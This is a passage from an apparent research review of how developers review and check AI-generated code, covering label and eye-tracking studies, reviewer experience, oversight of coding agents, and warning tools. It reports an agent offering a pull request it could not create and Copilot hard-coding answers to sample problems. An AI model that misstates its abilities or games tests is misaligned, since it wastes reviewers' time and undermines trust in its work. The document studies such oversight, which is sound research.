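When people do discuss an agent's code, the conversations run slightly longer than those about human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. In 6,519 of them, a person reviewed code from an agent. These had 11.8% more rounds than human reviews of human-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments compared with 1.76.

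The agent's own replies count towards that total, so the extra rounds don't necessarily mean that reviewers examined the code more closely. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create one. The reviewer answered, "I wish you'd tell me before you offer". The friendly offer took up the reviewer's time without improving the code.

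Zhong and colleagues also found that 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code sought to understand the change, compared with 31% on human-written code. Reviewers may have been less curious about the agents' reasoning, or may have doubted that asking would produce a useful answer. The figures exclude changes that nobody discussed.

Reviewers say their effort depends on what comes with the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The practitioners wanted a limited change, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would take responsibility after the merge. A courteous tone doesn't provide any of these. An agent can write a convincing rationale and a list of checks, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the account is true.

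Limited review doesn't appear to have let through unusually many known bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects and submitted by November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. But the agents mostly handled repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may carry less risk.

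## Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

Code review tools increasingly show whether an author used AI. Claude Code and some other agents now add a line naming themselves as co-author by default, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). Many developers distrust AI-generated code, so a label like this could make them more careful, though a polished or confident presentation could make them less careful. Several experiments have tested the effect of labels by tracking reviewers' eye movements.

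### What eye tracking measures

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, often 60 times a second or more, and software matches each position to a piece of code. When people read, their eyes pause, typically for a fifth of a second or longer, then jump to another spot. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps saccades.

People take in information mainly during fixations, so the total fixation time on a function shows how long someone spent processing it. Longer saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations, suggest that the person skimmed or skipped parts of the function rather than reading it closely.

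Both measures have other possible explanations. *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort, Trustworthiness Perceptions* reports more and longer fixations on Java code after researchers degraded its readability, organisation or apparent source. Long fixations can therefore mean that the code is hard to follow. Difficult text also tends to shorten saccades. A reviewer could study the discount function for a full minute, with short saccades, and never consider that two requests might arrive at the same time.

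### Human-written code with an AI label

For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to 10 minutes per file. The researchers took human-written code from two open-source projects, using versions that predated ChatGPT and Copilot, then shortened it and planted faults.

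In two of the four files, a comment falsely attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. On one six-line passage, which took about 15 seconds to review, the label added about 5 seconds. It added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference for very short or simple passages.

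The label barely changed the length of the saccades, which averaged 85 to 110 pixels with or without it. For most passages the difference was two or three pixels, much less than the width of a word. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly.

Saccade length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, though. A reviewer who stops at a condition and works out what would happen in an unusual case doesn't necessarily make shorter eye movements than one who reads it and moves on. Counting the defects participants found would have been a better test, but the researchers didn't do this, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. It is therefore unclear whether the extra time helped reviewers find more defects.

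The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, either as documentation or as a requirement to check the code against. Those who used it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. A plain "AI-generated" tag would give them no prompt to compare with the code, so it might have a smaller effect.

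In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed. One engineer had soon decided that "it's all code" and that all of it needed the same care. These participants may have described their method accurately and still spent longer on the labelled passages without noticing.

The other 12 said they had looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code still spent longer on the labelled files. Extra time is therefore not always a sign of suspicion, and a reviewer who spends it on style could easily miss a flaw in the logic.

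### Knowing that Copilot wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured how well people dealt with errors. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java programs containing 12 bugs that Copilot had produced. Participants had 20 minutes to check and repair each program and could use Copilot to help. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin.

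| | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | .042 |
| Fixation time per program | 254 s | 207 s | .050 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | .042 |
| Searches and jumps to related code, per program | 4.6 | 2.8 | .078 |
| Uses of Copilot per program | 11.2 | 6.1 | .093 |
| Time reading the instructions, per program | 49 s | 67 s | .029 |

The participants who knew the code's origin repaired about seven of the 12 bugs on average, compared with about five for the others. They also looked at the programs for longer and reported more effort. They seem to have searched through the code more, but the evidence for that is weaker.

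This is encouraging evidence that knowing code is AI-written can improve reviewers' results as well as their effort. But the groups were small, and the researchers compared them on many measures, so a p-value of .042 is not strong support. The informed group also used Copilot almost twice as often, so some of their extra repairs may have come from its suggestions. Everyone was also asked to repair code, which gave even the uninformed group reason to look for errors. A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change may not expect errors.

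Knowing that an AI wrote the code may have helped people interpret its strange parts. In a zoo program, Copilot had given lions feathers. In a path-finding program, it had hard-coded the answers to the sample problems, and some participants wondered whether the numbers had a special meaning. Someone who knew the program was AI-written could abandon that idea sooner. The label in the study by Khojah and colleagues couldn't help in this way, because it was false. Current assistants probably make such odd errors less often, so reviewers may now learn less from a true label about what to look for.

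Of the 14 participants in the uninformed group, 11 did not realise that an AI had written the code, even though Copilot was running in the same editor. Across both groups, 11 of the 28 participants praised the code's style and readability. Good presentation may therefore keep reviewers from becoming suspicious if nothing identifies the author.

Some developers believe they can recognise AI-written code without a label. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes one who said they could tell within five minutes that a colleague's pull request was almost entirely AI-generated. Another complained of comments that smelled like AI but said "I just can't prove it". Both may have been right, but reviewers can't count the AI-generated code they fail to recognise.

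### Urgency and reputation

Labels unrelated to AI can also change how long people look at code. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six patches to a Java charting program, with up to 10 minutes for each. They varied whether the bug report gave the patch a high or low priority, and whether the author was a "Senior Developer" paid $100 an hour or a "Developer" paid $40.

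| | High priority | Low priority | Senior author | Junior author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per patch | 449 s | 406 s | 429 s | 420 s |
| Fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 257 s | 252 s |
| Accuracy | 70% | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| Patches accepted | 56% | 50% | 54% | 57% |

A high priority significantly increased the time participants spent on a patch (p = .04) and their fixation time (p = .03). The other differences in the table could be due to chance. The extra effort fits the model of when checking seems worthwhile, because missing a defect would seem worse in a high-priority patch.

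The study can't show whether that effort helped. If the 222 reviews were split evenly and independent of one another, the seven-point difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is consistent with either a substantial benefit or a small loss.

Participants looked longer at the high-priority patches and also rated them as better overall. The author's seniority had no significant effect on time, accuracy or acceptance, but participants looked more at the relevant functions when the author was supposedly senior.

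For high-priority patches, participants shifted attention towards the tests. Bertram, Hong and colleagues had seen a similar shift in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020) when they told reviewers that a machine had written a patch. Reviewers who are more worried about a change may turn to the tests for evidence, but the tests help only if they cover the flaw.

The urgency experiment is dated 2026 but is probably older, because the same researchers presented *Exploring the Effects of Urgency and Reputation in Code Review* at a conference in 2024. One passage in the 2026 paper describes a different experiment, in which participants fixed bugs with a colleague or with Copilot, so the paper's details may not be fully reliable.

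### When a label and a confident summary conflict

A reviewer may see an AI label and a reassuring summary on the same pull request. Agarwal and colleagues' theory, based on practitioners' accounts, includes both scepticism and polish but doesn't establish which has the stronger effect.

The earlier example of the discount fix shows why the relative strength of the label and the confident summary matters. The reviewer first estimated a 20% chance of a defect, the summary lowered that estimate to 8%, and review seemed worthwhile only above 10%. If an AI label then raised the estimate by half, it would reach 12% and the reviewer would check the code. If the label raised it by only a tenth, it would reach 8.8% and the reviewer would skip the check. Both sizes for the label's effect are invented, and no experiment described here varied a label and an assistant's tone together.

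The order and prominence of the cues may matter too. Many developers read the agent's summary first and may have formed an opinion before they reach a one-line disclosure. Khojah and colleagues put their label directly above the code and highlighted it, so reviewers saw it while judging the code.

Knowing that the source is an AI does not seem to cancel the effect of tone. Everyone in the warm chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues knew they were reading a chatbot's answers, but they still agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly. People's trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor of checking than tone was, so the same label could affect two reviewers quite differently.

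Even if a label and a confident summary had equal and opposite effects on review time, the reviewer could still be worse at spotting the defect.

### Labels where most code is AI-written

A label may affect reviewers less as AI-generated code becomes normal. Butler and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in October and November 2025 with 447 engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The message describing the change disclosed AI assistance for two of them and said that no AI was used for the other two.

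The disclosure had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. A junior job title did lower the ratings, by 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence, so labels could affect the engineers' judgments. The job-title result also differs from that of Yabesi and colleagues, perhaps because professionals are more used than students to treating job titles as a sign of skill.

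In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The experiment had more than 1,000 participants, according to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025). Butler and colleagues report that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves, and that adopters showed almost none.

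Experienced AI users may still take labels into account when they check code. Butler and colleagues did not measure review time or count the bugs that engineers found, and a reviewer could think no less of a colleague for using AI while still reading the code more closely. The disclosure was also a single sentence without highlighting, which some engineers may have missed. Engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written remarks on code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 on code without it, so some of them noticed it, but the study can't show how many.

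Reviewers also have a good reason to give labels less weight as AI writes more of the code. Suppose that 20% of AI-written changes and 10% of human-written ones contain a defect. If AI writes half of all changes, a change of unknown origin has a 15% chance of a defect, and an AI label raises that to 20%. If AI writes 95% of changes, the chance is already 19.5%, so the label adds only half a percentage point. Reviewers could reasonably ignore it if they already treat every change as likely to be AI-written.

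In that situation, an unlabelled change would stand out more than a labelled one. Reviewers might relax because they assumed a person had written it, when the author had used AI without disclosing it. Even honest authors may not know what to disclose. Rahman and colleagues point out that prompting, generation and manual editing can be so mixed together that a reviewer can't easily tell AI-assisted code from AI-authored code.

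Familiarity might also reduce suspicion over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

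Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers grew used to agents' code and inspected it less. They note that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, which makes general leniency less likely, and that agents' changes did not get smaller, which makes easier reviews less likely.

But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were as careful as before. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't separate this effect from less careful reviewing. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that may only reflect longer queues.

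## Differences by programming experience and prior trust

Reviewers differ in programming experience as well as in familiarity with AI-generated code. Years of programming might protect them, since someone who can judge code directly has less need to rely on its presentation. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) tested this in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* by adding comments to AI-generated JavaScript and comparing programmers with different levels of expertise.

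### Comments and expertise in JavaScript

The experiment's 173 participants came from an online recruitment site. Nearly half worked in IT, and about 30% were students in related fields. Each got one of five short programming problems and had up to 10 minutes to solve it alone. They then saw a correct solution from ChatGPT 4, with or without comments, and had up to 10 more minutes to revise their own code. They could copy all of the solution, part of it or none.

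The researchers measured adoption by comparing each person's final code with the AI's. Two of their four measures counted identical lines. The other two used a plagiarism detector to compare the code's structure, so renaming a variable made no difference. All four measures ignored comments. The researchers combined these measures into one adoption score, and self-reported experience, JavaScript skill and familiarity with the topic into an expertise score.

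| Factor | Effect on adoption score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the AI's code | 0.336 | .027 |
| Expertise | −0.113 | .253 |
| Change in the effect of comments as expertise rises | −0.015 | .922 |

People adopted more of the solution when it had comments. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, if the researchers scaled the score in the usual way. Expertise did not significantly affect adoption or change the effect of comments. The published statistics imply that comments and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in adoption.

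Li and colleagues suggest that comments help beginners understand the code, while experts may take them as a sign of quality. If experts did take them that way, they were responding to polish. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

The results also don't show that comments affect beginners and experts equally. The last p-value in the table implies a wide margin of error, so for someone one standard deviation above the average in expertise, comments might have had anywhere from almost no effect to nearly twice the average effect. The sample had few very experienced programmers, since three-quarters of the participants had programmed for five years or less.

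Every AI solution in this experiment passed all the tests, so copying was always a sound decision. The study therefore can't show whether comments encourage people to adopt wrong code, or whether experts would notice the errors. Professional experience doesn't guarantee that they would, since the group that misjudged so many assertions in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues was mostly professionals.

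### Awareness of risk and reported checking

Willingness to check may vary with experience even if the effect of comments doesn't. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers in early 2026. All practised "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it.

The three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look correct and then misbehave. They differed more in how often they said they checked it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it, while about 45% of novices said they often did. The only people who reported never checking were non-developers.

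The table gives the typical (median) response to some of the survey's other statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I trust the code even if I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
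| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differ significantly only in the last two rows. Non-developers were about as likely as professionals to call themselves careful, but much more likely to get stuck once something went wrong. The two groups may also mean different things by "careful". A non-developer might test the online shop's discount fix by placing one order, while a professional might read the function and write a test.

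The evidence on willingness to check is therefore mixed, because answers to the question about frequency differed between groups but answers to the two statements about checking did not. Fawzy and colleagues describe a possible "perception–action gap", in which people at every experience level know that AI makes mistakes but beginners are less able to deal with them. They present this as a hypothesis, since the survey relied on self-reports and asked only about risks in general.

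The difference in checking between groups was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for people's AI use and the hours they spent coding without it. People who coded more without AI reported checking more often. Each step up a six-category scale of weekly hours was associated with 15% higher odds of more frequent checking, so the odds would roughly double from the lowest category to the highest.

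Regularly coding without AI may build the skill and habit of checking, or careful people may prefer to write their own code. The adjusted result doesn't mean that professional experience is irrelevant, because coding without AI is a large part of that experience. About half of the professionals did at least 11 hours of it a week, while 46% of the non-developers never did any.

### Junior developers who avoid what they can't check

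Beginners can also limit the risk by choosing which tasks they use AI for. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that they decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

Participants tended to use AI for page layouts, simple database operations and tests. They were more reluctant to use it for business rules, system architecture and infrastructure, where a correct answer depended on knowledge of the project. For example, a junior developer at the online shop might let an assistant restyle the checkout page but not decide when customers can combine discounts.

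This caution doesn't necessarily conflict with the non-developers' answers in the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, because the two groups face different choices. A junior developer who can't check infrastructure code can still use AI for web pages. Someone who can't read code at all could follow the same rule only by giving up AI-generated software or having someone else check it.

Even the junior developers sometimes broke their rule. One used AI to connect a program to Google Maps without knowing how the connection worked, then asked a colleague to review it and still felt uneasy. Another let AI write a business rule for a financial project without fully understanding it. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to reverse some operations.

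The participants may have been less careful than they believed. Nearly all of them said AI makes developers dependent, and nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. Bastos and Ribeiro also found most of their participants through personal contacts, so the group may not be typical of junior developers.

Several participants worried about how they would learn to judge code in future. One said that lessons from AI were "much more forgettable" than those learned by making a mistake and searching for the answer. If AI now writes the simple code that juniors used to practise on, some may gain years of experience without getting much better at finding errors. Years of experience would then predict reviewing ability less reliably than they do today.

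### Confidence in one's own checking

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 527 researchers who write code each described one task they gave to an AI tool and how they judged the result. Most were at American universities, and half had programmed for six years or more. They answered in the summer of 2025.

More than half said they had run the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person. The number of different checks they reported was unrelated to their years of programming or their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output (r = .05 for confidence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

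That confidence was more closely linked to how well people thought they could do the task alone (r = .30) and how well they thought the AI could do it (r = .33). Trust in a tool may make people feel more certain that they have judged its work correctly. But some tasks are easy both for the AI to do and for a person to check, and confidence would be reasonable there. People were more confident evaluating charts, for example, than evaluating bug fixes.

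Counting checks is a crude way to measure effort. Comparing a program's output with a published result is one check, but it may reveal more than running the code, skimming it and glancing at a chart, which count as three. Respondents may also have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention.

Less experienced programmers rated the AI's ability to do the task above their own, while those with more than about four years of programming rated themselves higher. Confidence in the AI was almost the same at every level of experience, so the difference came from people's confidence in themselves. A beginner whose reading of the discount function conflicts with the assistant's summary that it is "completely fixed" may therefore conclude that the mistake is their own, even without unusual faith in the assistant.

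*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an early AI assistant wrote significantly more insecure code than people without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the assistants have changed so much. Fawzy and colleagues write that no study has directly measured how the gap between confidence and code quality varies with experience.

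### How students' trust in Copilot changed

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* also reports new data on how trust develops. In spring 2025, 71 students on an advanced software course rated their trust in GitHub Copilot before and after an 80-minute class about it. They rated their trust again after a 10-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. About half had never used Copilot before the study.

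After the class, 49% of the students said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. Their average agreement with particular statements, on a scale of 1 to 5, changed less than readers might expect from these figures.

| Statement, paraphrased | Before the class | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
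| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I understand how it behaves, so I know what it will do next | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |

In these rows, the only significant changes were that students' understanding rose after the class and the perceived quality of Copilot's output rose after the project. Students' overall trust barely changed, and they remained reluctant to believe output they weren't sure about.

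Understanding Copilot better could help students decide where to check its code. Their instructor had deliberately shown them both correct and incorrect output. After the project, 37% of the students wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer, often because they had to do part of the work themselves. One student reported that Copilot designed the feature well but couldn't handle unusual cases.

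Students who feel able to predict a tool's behaviour may still predict it wrongly, though, and the researchers tested neither their predictions nor how much they checked its output. The study also had no comparison group, so the changes may partly reflect other things the students learned in those weeks.

Existing trust could still affect checking, as the warm chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggested. But trust is separate from programming experience, and an experienced programmer may trust an assistant because it has worked well for months.

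Personality might also affect how people respond to an assistant. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 12 studies that linked personality to opinions of AI tools. In one, more agreeable people were more inclined to follow an AI's advice. None of the 12 studies involved software developers, so the team surveyed 29 developers, 11 of whom responded again a year later.

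Wittig and colleagues found that more agreeable developers reported worse experiences with AI at work in the first survey but better ones in the second. Both results could be chance because the surveys had so few participants. The researchers also tested five personality traits in eight separate analyses, and about two of the 40 possible links would look significant even if personality had no effect. They asked developers about their opinions and experiences, not about checking code.

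### Oversight by new and experienced users of agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, based on usage logs rather than surveys. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent carry out every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, that share exceeded 40% among people who had used the agent at least 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

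The two trends suggest that, as users gain experience, their oversight shifts from approving each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, acknowledges that some of the change may reflect convenience, since manual approval is the default and people may switch it off as they get to know the product.

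Experienced users could be interrupting the agent more often without paying closer attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt only in sessions with automatic approval, and equally often in those sessions whatever their experience. Doubling the share of those sessions from 20% to 40% would then double interruptions from 5% to 10% of turns, which is close to the actual rise.

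The amount of oversight people lose by giving up manual approval depends on how many dangerous requests they were catching. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. But when Anthropic replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it.

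Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop could be due to fatigue or habit, or it could occur because people who approve requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. The testers also had less to lose than they would have on their own projects, because they were working in a test environment. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, and did not break them down by programming experience.

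If real users are similar, manual approval stops only about one dangerous command in seven, so an experienced user who stops using it gives up less protection than it might seem. People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although in some cases they may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

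Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares users by their knowledge of the task instead of their time with the tool. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the script must enforce. A senior engineer would count as a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar language.

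| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Agent's words per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Sessions in trouble that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |
| Sessions in trouble that users abandoned | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Experts got more work from each prompt, partly because they did different kinds of work. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 40% more from the bottom to the top. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test. Occupation mattered less than expertise, and in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

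The AI model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify and how often they corrected it, so these results can't independently show that experts check more. "Verified success" required evidence such as passing tests, committed code or the user's own confirmation. The incomplete discount fix could have met that standard, since it passed its test and would have satisfied a user who reloaded the page.

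These figures don't measure whether users read the finished code. Experienced users give agents more freedom during a session. Some may make up for it with better plans and a careful review at the end, while others may check less.

### Ability, willingness and susceptibility to style

Experience could affect how well people find errors, how willing they are to look for them, and how strongly style sways them. The evidence is strongest for ability, at least when a problem is already visible, since beginners in both the survey and the logs had more trouble recovering. The evidence on willingness is mixed. The JavaScript experiment offers one imprecise result, about comments, on whether experience changes the effect of style. The surveys, interviews and logs didn't vary an assistant's tone or confidence, so they can't show whether a friendly or confident assistant affects beginners more than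 experts.

The earlier model of when checking seems worthwhile suggests that beginners are not at greater risk from a confident summary than experienced reviewers. Suppose an experienced reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a defect and a beginner has a 20% chance. As before, a review takes 30 minutes, a missed defect takes up 10 hours, and a confident summary lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a defect from 20% to 8%.

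| | Experienced reviewer | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from a review, neutral summary | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Expected saving from a review, confident summary | 24 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Decision | Reviews only after the neutral summary | Skips the review either way |

The confident summary influences the beginner and the experienced reviewer equally, but it changes only the experienced reviewer's behaviour. A beginner who knows their limits already has little reason to check, because they probably wouldn't find the problem. Across 100 changes with 20 defects, the team would miss 10 defects that the experienced reviewer would have caught without the summary.

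Real beginners may overestimate their ability. If the beginner in this example expected to find half of the defects, as the experienced reviewer does, they would also review after the neutral summary and skip the review after the confident one. Skipping it would cause the team to miss only 4 more defects, the number the beginner would actually have found.

Experience might also make people harder to sway. If the confident summary lowered the experienced reviewer's estimate only to 15%, the expected saving would be 45 minutes, and the reviewer would still check the code.

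## Tools and review practices that increase checking

In the decision model, reviewers check a change when they expect the check to save more time than it takes. Reviewers may therefore check changes they would otherwise skip if a tool or team rule raises their estimate of the chance of a defect, makes the review quicker, or makes it more likely to catch a defect.

The table uses the earlier example, in which a confident summary lowers the reviewer's estimate from 20% to 8%. The last two columns cover 100 such changes, 20 of which contain a defect.

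| Measure | Expected saving | Time per review | Defects found | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 0 | 0 hours |
| A warning restores the 20% estimate | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 | 50 hours |
| A tool shortens the review | 24 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 | 33 hours |
| A tool raises the chance of finding a defect from 50% to 75% | 36 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 | 50 hours |

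All three measures get the reviewer to check again, but only the last would help a reviewer who already checks but misses half of the defects.

### Warnings and security instructions

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested warnings on 76 freelance developers who had to write code for storing passwords. Such code should save a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. In three of the four conditions, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5, an outdated hashing method that attackers can crack quickly.

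The study tested security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on password storage. These measures made participants more aware of security, but 32% of those who received a warning still accepted weak code. They mistakenly thought the code was secure, and many were confident that it was.

That 32% is a failure rate among people who were warned, so it doesn't measure how much the warning helped. It is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the warning, 32% would be 6 of 19 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. In their summary of the experiment, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026, *From Preventive to Reactive*) credit the prompts and guidelines, but not the warnings, with reducing insecure code.

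A warning can make a developer suspect a defect without giving them the knowledge to find it. A developer who doesn't know why MD5 is weak may look at the code again, see that it does scramble the password, and feel reassured. The warnings about the rigged suggestions were also all correct, whereas a real tool would raise some false alarms, and developers might learn to ignore its warnings.

The same research group got clearer results from a plain instruction. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 80 freelancers and 21 students, who could use ordinary AI assistants. Some participants were told to store the password securely, some were told to use an AI tool, some were given both instructions and some were given neither. Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly improved the code, and adding the instruction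 to use AI did not weaken the effect.

The instruction may have worked by changing what people asked the AI for, rather than how closely they checked its answer. Developers often leave security out of their requests. Bappy and colleagues watched professional engineers do security-related tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none included a security requirement in their first prompt, even when they had just described the relevant risk in an interview.

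The wording of a request also affects the code a model writes. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) found that asking models for a "secure and clean" login system brought only modest gains. Naming explicit security standards worked better but still left gaps. For the discount fix, "make sure it works when two requests arrive at the same instant" would probably work better than "make sure it is reliable", but the developer has to think of simultaneous requests first.

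### Showing programmers the alternatives

*HiLDe* goes further than a warning by showing what else the AI model could have written. If the model suggests code that uses a weak hashing method, the programmer can click on the highlighted name, see stronger methods with a short explanation of each, and swap one in. In the decision model, this makes checking take less effort and more likely to succeed, since the programmer doesn't need to know the alternatives in advance.

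HiLDe's developers tested it with 18 programmers, 16 of them students. Each completed two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary code-completion tool that used the same model and could show up to five versions of a whole completion. Nobody told them to focus on security.

| | HiLDe | Ordinary tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | .01 |
| Time before accepting a suggestion | 76 s | 36 s | < .001 |
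| Time per task | 515 s | 396 s | .053 |
| Confidence in the solution (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | .8 |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe and took about two minutes longer per task. The extra time seems to have helped them find security problems. Participants deliberately repaired security problems 42 times, 71% of them with HiLDe, so the improvement didn't come only from the model writing safer code. They reported no significant increase in mental effort or frustration.

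HiLDe did worse on one kind of flaw. In a task about restricting access to a folder, participants often picked an alternative that blocked one simple attack, but none picked the function that also stops attackers from using a link to a file elsewhere. One participant fixed the problem completely, using the ordinary tool and outside documentation. A list of alternatives may discourage people from looking beyond it.

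The sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, so they can't show whether programmers would keep opening the alternatives after months of use. HiLDe works on completions of a few lines, and in early trials, too many highlights overwhelmed users. A coding agent that writes hundreds of lines makes far more choices than a reviewer could inspect this way.

### Committing to a judgment first

Forced engagement means making people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. Researchers also call these measures cognitive forcing functions. They prevent people from skipping the check, even when a defect seems unlikely. They may also make the check more effective, because people form a view before the AI's answer can influence them.

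Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

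| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

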